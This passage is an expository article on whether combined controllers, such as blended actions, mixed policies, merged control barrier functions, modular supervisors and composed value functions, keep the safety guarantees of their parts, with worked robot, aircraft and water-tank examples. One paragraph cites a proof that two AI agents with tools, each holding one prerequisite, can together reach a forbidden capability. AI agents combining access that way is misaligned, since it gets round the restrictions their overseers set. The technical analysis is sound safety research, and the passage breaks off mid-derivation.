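# Do combined controllers keep the safety guarantees of their parts?

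## Controllers, safety properties and ways of combining them

A controller is a rule that selects what a machine does next, given its situation. Engineers rarely design one in a single piece. They might run a planner that gets a vehicle to its destination together with a module that keeps it off the pavement, or train several skills separately and run them in sequence. Some of these parts come with a guarantee, such as a proof that the vehicle never leaves the road. The combined controller can lose that guarantee even when every part is correct.

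### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building. The robot's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, which in this example is its location. An *action* is a move it can make from that state. At one junction, the robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route takes one minute but passes an open stairwell, so the robot arrives with probability 0.95 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.05. The long route takes three minutes, and the robot always arrives.

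The states, the actions and the probabilities of each next state make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP usually also has a reward, a number the robot collects at each step. In this example, the robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every minute it spends.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define a *policy* (here the same as a "controller") as a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) let the choice depend on the whole path so far. This wider definition matters for combined controllers, which may have to remember which part was just in use.

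The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h,a_h) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, always taking the short route is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 at the junction, and always taking the long route is worth −3 + 10 = 7. A policy that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin is worth 7.75. A robot that maximizes this reward therefore takes the short route past the stairwell, so any guarantee against falling has to come from something other than maximizing this reward.

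### Three things "safe" can mean

The strictest guarantee is that the bad event never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this precise by treating a requirement as a set of allowed executions, each an infinite sequence of states. The requirement is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Never enter the stairwell" is a safety property because a violation happens at an identifiable moment. "Deliver the parcel eventually" is not, because a robot that hasn't delivered yet may still do so, but adding a ten-minute deadline makes it one. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the idea to numerical scores. A score is safe if, whenever a run scores below a given value, some finite beginning of the run already rules out reaching that value. The long route meets the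 hard requirement, but any policy that takes the short route with positive probability fails it.

A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of the bad event. Heck and colleagues call a policy safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, both routes are safe. At 0.02, the policy is safe only if the robot takes the short route at most 40% of the time. No single run can refute such a guarantee, because a robot with a small probability of falling can still fall. The guarantee concerns all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

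The third kind limits expected cost and is easy to mistake for the second. If a wet patch of floor replaces the stairwell and each minute there costs 1, a policy that enters the patch with probability 0.1 and leaves after a minute has an expected cost of 0.1. So does a policy that enters with probability 0.01 and gets stuck for ten minutes. Both satisfy the same limits on expected cost, although the first enters the patch ten times as often. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.1 also keeps the probability at or below 0.1. The converse does not hold, and a limit on expected cost does not guarantee the same limit on probability if the cost is discounted or an unsafe step costs less than 1.

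Guarantees become more complicated when a learning algorithm adds a probability of its own. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects meets a limit on *expected* cost. The paper notes that a single trajectory may still exceed the limit. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks, papers on safe reinforcement learning often solve different problems, and a combination that preserves one of these guarantees may well lose another.

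### What a certificate covers

"Verified" has several meanings too. It can mean that a property has been proved for a model, either by a program that explores every state of a finite MDP or by a theorem prover that works from equations of motion. It can mean that the action in every state meets a condition. An engineer finds a safe set of states and lists the permitted actions for each state, which are those certain to keep the system in the set. Or it can mean that the controller has passed a statistical test. If a policy completes 300 independent runs without a fall, one can say with 95% confidence that its probability of falling in a run is below 1%, because a policy that fell more often would complete 300 runs without a fall less than 5% of the time.

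These certificates can fail when policies are combined. For example, suppose a robot moves through a building with an east and a west corridor, each with a stairwell. One policy always goes east and brakes at the eastern stairs, and the other always goes west and brakes at the western stairs. A proof or a test of each policy's runs will confirm that the robot never falls. But if a coin toss at every step decides which policy moves the robot, it can enter the east corridor under the eastern policy and then be switched to the western one. The western policy never reached this corridor in its own runs, and it drives on at full speed without braking for the stairs. Both certificates were correct, but each covered only the runs of one policy acting alone.

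The coin would have done no harm if both policies had kept to the permitted actions of one common safe set, since each of those actions keeps the robot inside the set. Statistical tests are the most easily invalidated by combining controllers, because they sample the situations that the tested policy brings about, and a second part changes those situations. All three kinds of certificate also depend on assumptions about the surroundings, such as that the floor is dry and that nothing else sends commands to the motors. Adding a part often breaks the second assumption.

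### How far one policy departs from another

Some guarantees depend on staying close to a trusted policy, called the *reference policy*, so they need a measure of distance. Suppose the reference policy takes the long route with probability 0.9 and the short one with probability 0.1, while a new policy takes each with probability 0.5. The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, which is 5 for the short route and about 0.56 for the long one. Only the short route can lead to a fall, with probability 0.05, so the reference policy falls with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the new one with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, five times as often. In general, if no trajectory is more than K times as probable under the new policy as under the reference policy, then no event is more than K times as probable. A trajectory's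 ratio is the product of the ratios at its steps, so three steps with a ratio of 5 give a ratio of 125.

The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the same ratio under the new policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

For the two policies above, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the policies gives 0.37, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Because it is an average, it can also be small when the probability of a rare action changes a lot. If the reference takes the short route once in 10,000 times and the new policy takes it once in 100, the KL divergence is only about 0.04, but the density ratio of this dangerous action is 100.

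### Ways of combining parts

Designers combine parts at different points between observation and movement:

- They blend actions: the motors receive a weighted average of the commands that the parts issue.
- They combine value functions, for example by adding the value of each action for delivery to its value for avoiding stairs, and the robot takes the action with the best total. In entropy-regularized control, which charges a policy for departing from a default, some combinations of this kind are exact.
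- They intersect permitted actions, so that the robot may do only what every safety part permits. A *shield*, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is not permitted, can enforce the result.
- They switch in sequence: one skill runs until it has finished, and the next starts from wherever it stopped.
- They mix or multiply action probabilities. Mixing averages the probabilities that the parts assign to each action; multiplying takes their product and rescales it to sum to 1.

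Blending and mixing look similar on paper but behave very differently. Suppose a pillar is straight ahead, and one controller steers 30 degrees to the left while the other steers 30 degrees to the right. An equal blend of their actions steers straight into the pillar. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, made the general point that in shared control, where a person and a machine both steer, the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), an automated search for failures found collisions even with a nearly optimal human operator, because the human and robot inputs, each collision-free, sometimes pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle.

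A controller that mixes the two parts' probabilities equally goes left half the time and right half the time, and never selects the middle. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) also mixes probabilities, with a weight that varies from state to state according to the confidence placed in the human and in the machine. Mixing can still be unsafe, as the two corridors showed, and a robot that samples a new action at every step may swerve left, then right, and still reach the pillar. Multiplying the probabilities is stricter, because an action has probability zero in the product if either part gives it probability zero. A mixture rules out an action only if both parts do.

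### Which combinations are closed

A guarantee Φ and a way of combining ⊕ form a *closed* pair if, whenever two parts each satisfy Φ, their combination under ⊕ also satisfies Φ. If the parts have different guarantees, the whole should satisfy both. If only one part has a guarantee, as when a verified safety module is combined with an unverified task policy, that guarantee must hold whatever the other part does. For example, if the guarantee is that a controller takes only actions permitted by a single safe set, mixing the parts' probabilities preserves it, however strict the guarantee is. Blending the parts' actions, however, can break a guarantee of avoiding a pillar. Switching between parts can break a bound on the probability of failure. Heck and colleagues show that a policy which follows one safe policy on some histories and another safe policy on the rest can exceed the threshold that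 both meet.

Alpern and Schneider note that safety properties are closed under intersection, so "never enter the stairwell" and "never block the fire door" together form one safety property. This result is about requirements. It does not imply that any controller can meet both, let alone that combining a controller for each will produce one that does.

Computer scientists have long known that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a proof for AI agents with tools, in which two agents each hold one of the two prerequisites for a forbidden capability and can reach it only together. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on a method for checking such cases, acknowledges that the general observation is not new. It is more useful to find conditions under which combining safe parts does produce a safe whole.

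### Contracts, and two water tanks

*Contracts* are the standard way to state such conditions. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) uses the usual definition, in which a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, called the assumption and the guarantee. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G, so its behaviours outside A are unrestricted. When components are combined, the composite contract guarantees everything that they guarantee separately. Its assumption is the weakest condition on the environment that, together with those guarantees, ensures every component's assumption. The environment therefore does not have to ensure an assumption that another component's guarantee already covers. *ScenicProver* (2025) applies the same kind of algebra to systems with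 learned components.

*Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (Lunel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) works out an example with two water tanks, each with its own controller. The outflow of tank 1 is the inflow of tank 2. The example uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous physical change.

| | Tank 1 | Tank 2 |
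|---|---|---|
| Valve under control | inlet | outlet |
| Controller opens the valve at | 3.5 or below | 9.7 or above |
| Controller closes the valve at | 6.5 or above | 2.3 or below |
| Guaranteed water level | 3 to 7 | 2 to 10 |
| Controller runs at least every | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Tank stays safe without control for | 0.2 s | 0.15 s |

In the contracts for tank 1, the controller assumes that the level is between 3 and 7 and guarantees the right valve setting, while the tank assumes the right valve setting and guarantees a level between 3 and 7. The proof avoids circularity by working forward in time. Both conditions hold at the start, and neither a run of the controller nor a period of water flow can make either one false. Water leaves tank 1 at 0.75 per second, so with the inlet shut the level drops by 0.15 in 0.2 seconds, well within the gap of 0.5 between the threshold of 3.5 and the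 limit of 3.

Lunel and colleagues prove that the combined system keeps all the guarantees of its parts under a few conditions. No part may change a variable that another part also changes or that appears in another part's guarantee. The contracts must be compatible, meaning that running one part never makes another part's assumptions false. Every part must also preserve a formula that relates the controllers' measurements to the actual values. In the formula for tank 1, the actual level equals the last measured level plus the net inflow (inflow minus outflow) multiplied by the time since that measurement.

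The safety proof also depends on timing. If each controller has its own processor, they react within 0.05 seconds, the slower of their two reaction times. If they share a processor, the times add up to 0.07 seconds. The proof holds in both cases, because the two tanks together can go without control for up to 0.15 seconds, the shorter of the times each can go alone. Adding a third program that needs 0.1 seconds to the shared processor raises the total to 0.17 seconds. The proof then no longer holds, even though the valve rules are unchanged, but the tanks may well stay within their limits.

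Robots usually cannot meet this theorem's non-interference condition. The water controllers each have their own valve, but a policy that delivers parcels and a policy that avoids stairs drive the same wheels. Each policy changes the variables on which the other's guarantee depends, so the theorem does not apply to them. It also does not apply to two avoidance rules that share a steering wheel.

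## When two separately verified avoidance rules conflict

Two avoidance rules that act on the same control can conflict even in the easiest setting, where the machine moves predictably and both rules are hard safety properties. An engineer verifies such a rule by finding a safe set, meaning a set of states that the machine can always stay within. The states that lie in both rules' safe sets may not form a safe set themselves, because the action that keeps the machine in one set may push it out of the other.

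### A wall and a minimum speed

Suppose a small aircraft flies in a straight line towards a wall. Its state is its position x and its speed v, and its controller chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. Rule A requires x to stay at or below 1, where the wall stands. Rule B requires v to stay at or above 0.5, because the aircraft stalls at lower speeds.

Under full braking, an aircraft with speed v stops after a distance of v²/2. The safe set for rule A therefore contains the forward-moving states with x + v²/2 ≤ 1. The safe set for rule B contains every state with v ≥ 0.5, since the aircraft can hold its speed with an acceleration of 0. The state x = 0, v = 1 lies in both sets. From there, a controller that follows only rule A can brake and stop at x = 0.5, and one that follows only rule B can fly at speed 1 forever. No controller can follow both rules, because even the slowest flight that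 rule B permits, which brakes to 0.5 in half a second and then holds that speed, reaches the wall after 1.75 seconds.

The conflict appears only near the end of this flight, after 1.5 seconds, when the aircraft is at x = 0.875 with v = 0.5. It needs all of the remaining distance of 0.125 to stop, so rule A requires an acceleration of −1. It is also at its minimum speed, so rule B requires an acceleration of at least 0. Each rule still permits some action, but no action satisfies both. At every other state in the overlap, some action does satisfy both, so an engineer who checked a sample of states would probably miss the conflict.

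Stronger brakes would not help, because the two-second argument depends only on the minimum speed. The conflict would disappear if rule B were instead "x stays at or above 0", which would keep a vehicle that can reverse from hitting a second wall behind it. The overlap would then be a safe set, because the vehicle never has to brake for both walls at once.

One can find out which case applies by starting with the overlap, removing every state from which no single action keeps the machine in the remaining set, and repeating until no more states are removed. This removes every state for the aircraft and none for the two walls. For other pairs of rules, it may leave a smaller safe set. But the calculation has to consider both rules and all the state variables together, and verifying the rules separately was supposed to avoid that work.

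### Control barrier functions

Engineers often write an avoidance rule as a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, set out the standard theory for systems whose rate of change is linear in the action, $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

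$$\dot h(s,a) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at the edge h may not fall at all. If some action satisfies the inequality in every state, h is a *control barrier function*. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies it then keeps the system in the safe set, provided that the system starts there.

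This leads to a simple safety filter. A task controller outputs an action without accounting for safety, and the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. For the aircraft, one can use h_A = 1 − x − v²/2 and h_B = v − 0.5, with α(h) = 2h. At x = 0, v = 1, rule A's inequality is a ≤ 0 and rule B's is a ≥ −1. If the task controller outputs an acceleration of 0.5, the filter changes it to 0. Each function is a valid barrier on its own, even with the limits on acceleration, because an acceleration of −1 always satisfies rule A's inequality and an acceleration of 0 always satisfies rule B's.

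A filter for several rules imposes all their inequalities together, and Molnar and Ames point out that these may have no common solution even if each can be solved alone. They give an exact test. Multiply the inequalities by non-negative weights chosen so that the action cancels out, and add them up. The filter has a solution in a state if and only if the resulting inequality, which no longer contains the action, holds for every such choice of weights. For the aircraft, it reads

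$$\alpha(h_A) + v\,\alpha(h_B) \;\ge\; v$$

At x = 0, v = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so the filter has a solution. At x = 0.875, v = 0.5 the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5, so it has none.

The filter can also run out of solutions before either rule is close to being violated. At x = 0.6, v = 0.6, for example, rule A's inequality requires an acceleration below about −0.27, while rule B's requires at least −0.2. The inequalities conflict this early because α makes the aircraft slow down, and stop slowing down, well before it reaches the edges of the safe sets. A steeper α postpones the failure, but no α prevents it.

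### Merging several barriers into one

Another approach is to merge the barriers into a single function, so that the filter has only one inequality to satisfy. To keep several rules at once, the smallest of the functions h₁, …, h_N must stay at or above zero. The minimum has kinks, so Molnar and Ames replace it with a smooth *soft minimum*:

$$h(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i(s)}$$

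This soft minimum is never larger than the true minimum and is at most ln N / κ smaller. Every state with h ≥ 0 therefore satisfies all the rules, and a larger κ excludes fewer states that satisfy them. A similar soft maximum expresses "at least one of these rules holds". Molnar and Ames use it to describe a rectangular obstacle, which a robot avoids by staying to its left, to its right, above it or below it. They nest the two operations to describe three obstacles with twelve conditions, and a network of four roads with eight boundaries. In their simulations of both cases, an agent whose controller directly sets its velocity reaches its goals safely.

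These constructions guarantee that the merged function describes the right region to within a known error, but not that it is a control barrier function, which Molnar and Ames say requires additional conditions. For example, with κ = 10, the edge of the aircraft's merged region includes a state at about x = 0.77, v = 0.60 where the effects of the action on the two rules cancel out, and h falls by about 0.37 per second whatever the controller does.

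*Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) proves that a filter based on the soft minimum keeps every rule, assuming that the action affects the merged function at every point of its edge. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) requires this only at edge points where the function would not rise if the action were zero. The aircraft violates both versions of the assumption at the state just described. Merging two incompatible rules therefore turns their conflict into a violated assumption about a single function, which may be easier to check.

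*Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the smoothing error and allows requirements such as "at least three of these four rules hold". To enforce "at least r rules", the method finds the r-th largest barrier function value in each state and imposes one inequality per rule, although the number of acceptable combinations of rules can be far larger. The further a rule's value is from the r-th largest, the looser its inequality. The method still requires a check that all the inequalities can be satisfied at once, and the paper leaves a full account of when they can to future work.

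### Limits on the actuators

Many of these results assume that the controller can choose an action of any size. Suppose an engineer protects the wall with the barrier h = (1 − x) − v, which keeps the speed at or below the distance to the wall. At the edge of this region, the barrier inequality requires an acceleration of −v or less. With unlimited brakes this is always possible, so h is a valid barrier. But at x = −2 and v = 3, the acceleration must be −3 or less. A vehicle that can only brake at −1 needs a distance of 4.5 to stop and has 3, so it hits the wall even though it started with h ≥ 0. The barrier used earlier, 1 − x − v²/2, avoids this because it was derived from the real braking distance.

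Rabiee and Hoagg note that barriers are harder to verify when actions have limits, and harder still when several barriers describe the safe set. They make the command to the motors part of the state. The controller then sets how fast the command changes instead of the command itself, so a limit on the command becomes another rule about the state, and the soft minimum can merge it with the others. They tested the soft-minimum filter in simulation on a wheeled robot with speed limits, among six obstacles inside a wall, and the robot reached four different goals safely. The edge assumption still has to hold for the enlarged state. No construction of this kind can keep the aircraft with the minimum speed safe, so some assumption must fail in that case.

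### When averaging two actions is safe

The barrier inequality is linear in the action, so if two controllers propose actions a₁ and a₂ that both satisfy it in the same state, any weighted average of those actions with non-negative weights that sum to 1 also satisfies it. The set of permitted actions is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The same holds for several linear inequalities together, and for limits such as −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. At x = 0, v = 1, the aircraft's filter permits every acceleration from −1 to 0, so it also permits any blend of two accelerations in that range.

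The condition has to hold in the state where the controllers are blended. In the previous section's example, one controller steers 30 degrees to the left of a pillar and the other 30 degrees to the right. If the pillar has a radius of 1 and the robot starts 3 from its centre at a speed of 1, either controller alone takes the robot past the centre at a distance of 1.5, so checking that path finds no collision. An equal blend of the two moves the robot straight ahead at a speed of 0.87, and it hits the pillar.

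Checking both controllers against a barrier function would have revealed the problem. With h equal to the squared distance from the centre minus 1, and α(h) = h, a robot 1.5 from the centre may approach it at a speed of no more than 0.42. A controller that steers only 30 degrees aside at full speed approaches at 0.87, so it violates the inequality directly in front of the pillar. The controller never reaches that position on its own, but blending it with the other one takes the robot there. If both controllers had satisfied the inequality in every state, the blended robot would have slowed down in front of the pillar instead of hitting it, though it might have stayed stuck there.

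Song, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, use this linearity to reuse drone controllers. Their controllers solve linearly solvable control problems, in which a weighted mixture of old solutions can solve a new problem exactly. The old problems share the same dynamics and running costs but have different destinations, and the mixture gives more weight to controllers whose destinations are close to the new one. Barrier inequalities keep each old controller safe, and a further barrier filter corrects the mixed action. As long as this final filter finds a permitted action in every state, it enforces the barriers even if the controllers in the mixture were unsafe. Song and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a single drone and on two cooperating teams among obstacles.

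### Why avoidance can require an abrupt switch

A single learned controller can make the same mistake as the blend. A neural network's actions usually vary continuously with the state, so a network that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others will steer somewhere in between from the positions in the middle. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zou, Lyu and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated car with a stationary obstacle on its path. Near the centre of the road, the continuous controllers drove straight at the obstacle. They compared starts at the exact centre with starts one centimetre to either side, and they note that the dangerous starting positions make up a tiny fraction of the whole, which is why tests from random positions had seemed to show safe behaviour.

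Their remedy is a network that outputs several weighted candidate actions and takes the one with the highest weight. A slight change in the car's position can therefore switch its choice from left to right. On a real robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, this controller avoided a square obstacle from every starting position they tried, while the continuous controller hit the obstacle when it started from the centre.

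Zou and colleagues also prove that in some tasks no continuous controller can succeed. In one such task, the possible starting positions form a ring around an obstacle, and the goal region lies to one side of it. A continuous controller takes neighbouring starts to neighbouring places, so the ring remains a closed loop as the robots move. To end up inside the goal region, the loop would have to pass across the obstacle, so at least one robot would hit it. On the road, however, a continuous controller could pass the obstacle on the same side from every start, though some routes would be longer, so the theorem does not show that the collisions there were unavoidable.

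The theorem also limits what barrier filters can achieve. If a continuous filter keeps a robot from hitting an obstacle wherever it starts in such a ring, there is at least one starting point in the ring from which the robot cannot reach the goal.

### Supervisors that block each other

Supervisory control theory, which studies systems that move from one discrete event to the next, has an exact condition for this kind of failure. A supervisor tracks the events so far and disables some of the possible next ones, though it cannot disable uncontrollable events such as breakdowns. Two supervisors can run together by allowing an event only if both allow it. The pair keeps the safety rules of both, because each supervisor alone would have allowed every sequence of events that the pair allows. But the pair may *block*, meaning that it reaches a point from which it can no longer complete the task.

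Suppose a delivery robot stands between an outer and an inner door. To finish, it must lock the outer door and open the inner one. One supervisor prevents it from opening the inner door until the outer one is locked. Another, which keeps an escape route open, prevents it from locking the outer door until the inner one is open. The robot can finish under either supervisor alone, but under both it can do neither step, so it waits between the doors forever without breaking either rule.

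Wonham and Ramadge (1988), in *Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gave the condition that rules this out. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of completed runs that the two supervisors allow, and let a bar denote all the beginnings of those runs. The supervisors are *nonconflicting* if

$$\overline{K_1 \cap K_2} = \overline{K_1} \cap \overline{K_2}$$

The condition is that whenever each supervisor could still complete the task alone, some continuation completes it under both. If each supervisor alone is nonblocking and this condition holds, the pair is nonblocking too. For the robot between the doors, the condition already fails at the start, because each supervisor allows a run that completes the task but no such run is allowed by both.

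The robot can at least stand still, so the conflict only stops it from making the delivery. The aircraft can't do this because it must have some acceleration at every moment, so it breaks one of its two rules when no action satisfies both.

### Interconnected systems with separate controls

Separately designed controllers combine more reliably when each has its own part of the system to control. Liu and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers*, prove that local safety controllers for interconnected subsystems keep the whole system safe under these conditions:

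- The whole system is safe exactly when each subsystem is within its own limits.
- Each control input belongs to only one subsystem.
- Each local controller keeps its subsystem within its limits for any influence that its neighbours can have while they are within theirs.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system first became unsafe in a given step, at least one subsystem would have left its limits in that step. But all its neighbours were still within theirs when the step began, so its local controller should have prevented this.

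The aircraft's rules violate the condition on inputs, because both act through the same acceleration. A rule that two cars must stay five metres apart violates the condition on limits, because whether one car's position is safe depends on where the other car is. An engineer can avoid this with a stricter rule, such as reserving a separate stretch of road for each car. Ong and colleagues likewise find joint feasibility less of a problem in teams of robots, where each robot has its own inputs.

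Requiring controllers to tolerate anything their neighbours might do can reduce the number of states from which they can guarantee safety. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017) computed controllers for four rooms in a circle, each with its own heater and safe temperature range. They divided each range into 5, 10 or 20 intervals and counted the combinations of intervals from which the controllers could keep all four rooms safe.

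| Intervals per room | All combinations | One controller for all rooms | Local controllers that model the neighbouring rooms | Local controllers that model only their own room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 525 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,900 | 8,710 | 0 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 145,180 | 143,480 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column would remain with a finer grid, because no heater setting that ignores the neighbouring rooms' actual temperatures can guarantee that the second room stays between 19 and 22 degrees. That range is 3 degrees wide. The neighbours' temperatures may vary by 5 and 3 degrees within their own limits, and 45% of that variation, or 3.6 degrees, passes into the room at each step. When the local controllers take the neighbouring temperatures into account and the grid is fine enough, they do almost as well as a single controller for the whole building.

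Sharing information in this way brings back a risk of conflict. Meyer and colleagues prove that the combined controller is safe wherever it permits an action. However, they warn that when local models share state variables, it may permit no action in any state, even though each local controller permits some actions.

In the heating example, a single controller for the real building works from about 91% of the combinations, while the fully local controllers work from none. This contradicts a stronger claim by Liu and Zamani, that if each local controller permits as much as possible, the combined controller does too. Meyer and colleagues prove a similar result, but only for a model assembled from the local models, which already treats each room's neighbours as unpredictable.

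When engineers simplify each component separately, rounding means that the output of one component no longer exactly equals the input of the next. In *Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and colleagues (2020) allow a bounded difference between the two and calculate how large the bound must be for the simplified system to represent the real one. They report that, for safety requirements that divide up by component, building the controller from the bottom up loses nothing compared with computing it for the whole simplified system at once. They applied the method to an electrical microgrid and a road traffic network.

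## Adding and averaging optimal controllers

If each part is the best policy for some reward, a designer can add or average the parts' value functions and let the robot act on the result. In most problems the resulting values are wrong, because an action's value includes later rewards, and each part's value function is calculated as if the robot will go on to follow that part's policy.

### Problems in which solutions add up

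Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) describes a class of problems in which one kind of sum of optimal controllers is exact. The controller starts from *passive dynamics* p(x′|x), the probabilities of each next state x′ if it does nothing. It may replace them with any probabilities u(x′|x), as long as moves that are impossible under p stay impossible. Its total cost is the KL divergence between u and p, plus a running cost q(x) in each state and a final cost f(x) in the *boundary state* where the run ends.

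Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x. The *desirability* of the state is z(x) = e^(−v(x)), which is high where the remaining cost is low. The best controller makes each next state more likely in proportion to its desirability. Substituting this into the equation for v removes the minimization and leaves

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\, z(x')$$

This equation is linear, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. If the parts have desirabilities z₁, …, z_K, then Σ w_k z_k solves the problem with final cost

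$$f(x) = -\ln \sum_{k} w_k\, e^{-f_k(x)}$$

The combined controller's final cost is a soft minimum of the parts' final costs. The parts must share passive dynamics, running cost and boundary states, and may differ only in their final costs.

The composite policy mixes the parts' probabilities, and the weight of part k in state x is proportional to w_k z_k(x). A part therefore has more influence where its goal is easy to reach. Todorov tried this on a model of a two-jointed human arm with about 20 million states. Mixing the controllers for two distant targets gave a controller that takes the hand to one target or the other, depending on where the hand starts, and can change targets if something pushes the hand on the way.

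### The sum means "or"

A soft minimum is low wherever any single part's cost is low, so the composite task is to satisfy one part *or* another, and the arm reaches only one of its targets. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about Todorov's rule. It matters a great deal when one of the parts is meant to avoid a hazard.

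Suppose a robot at a junction enters either a stairwell or a hallway, each with probability 0.5 under the passive dynamics, and the run then ends. The task part gives both places a final cost of 0. The avoidance part gives the hallway 0 and the stairwell an infinite cost. With equal weights of 0.5, the composite cost of the stairwell is

$$-\ln\left(0.5\,e^{0} + 0.5\,e^{-\infty}\right) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

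Averaging turns the absolute ban into a small penalty. The stairwell has desirability 0.5 and the hallway 1, so the composite policy enters the stairwell with probability 1/3. Cutting the task part's weight to 0.01 and raising the other part's to 0.99 increases the penalty to 4.6 and lowers the probability to about 1%, but the probability reaches zero only if the task part has zero weight.

The composite keeps guarantees that all its parts have. If every part gives the stairwell infinite cost, so does the composite. It also keeps a risk threshold that all its parts meet. Multiplying the composite policy's probabilities along a whole path cancels the intermediate desirabilities, so the composite behaves as if the robot had picked one part at random at the start and followed it to the end. Its probability of any bad event is therefore a weighted average of the parts' probabilities. A coin toss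 at every step, as in the two corridors, lacks this property because its weights do not follow the desirabilities.

This is little help to a designer who combines a task policy with a separate safety part, because usually only one of the two has the guarantee. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by applying a barrier filter to such a mixture, since the filter does not depend on the weights.

Approximation causes a further difficulty. Todorov replaced a family of 200 final costs on a disk-shaped region with 40 or 70 components and compared the result with a direct solution. The components approximated the desirability z well, but the cost v = −ln z was harder to approximate. Near the boundary, the approximate desirability sometimes fell to zero or below, where its logarithm is undefined. Even where it stays positive, small errors in a desirability close to zero cause large errors in the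 cost, and a controller most needs to avoid these low-desirability states.

### When actions have random results

Todorov's controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. Most controllers can only choose an action and accept its consequences. van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the rule for entropy-regularized control with actions. The policy earns rewards and pays a *temperature* τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. Write Q_k(s,a) for the best value part k can obtain after taking action a in state s. If the tasks' rewards differ only where a run ends, and the new task's reward there is their soft maximum, then its exact value function is

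$$Q(s,a) = \tau \ln \sum_k w_k\, e^{Q_k(s,a)/\tau}$$

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the largest of the parts' values, and the weights no longer affect it. The penalty for entering the stairwell in the earlier example would be τ ln 2, which also approaches zero.

The proof requires deterministic dynamics, and van Niekerk and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent has three actions that lead at random to a red, purple or blue state. One part receives a reward of 1 for reaching purple, the other for reaching blue.

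| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two parts' values | True value for "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combination picks a or b, although c always succeeds. Each part counts the other's goal as a failure, so neither accounts for the fact that all of c's outcomes are good. If the red state were a stairwell, the robot would fall in one run out of ten, even though it could always avoid falling.

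### Averaging values to get "and"

To deliver a parcel *and* avoid the stairs, a designer can average the two rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues approximate the value function for this averaged reward by averaging the parts' value functions, Q_avg = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2. They use entropy regularization in the form of a bonus for random choices. At a temperature of 1, the true value function Q* for the averaged reward satisfies

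$$Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a) - C(s,a) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a)$$

where C is the solution of

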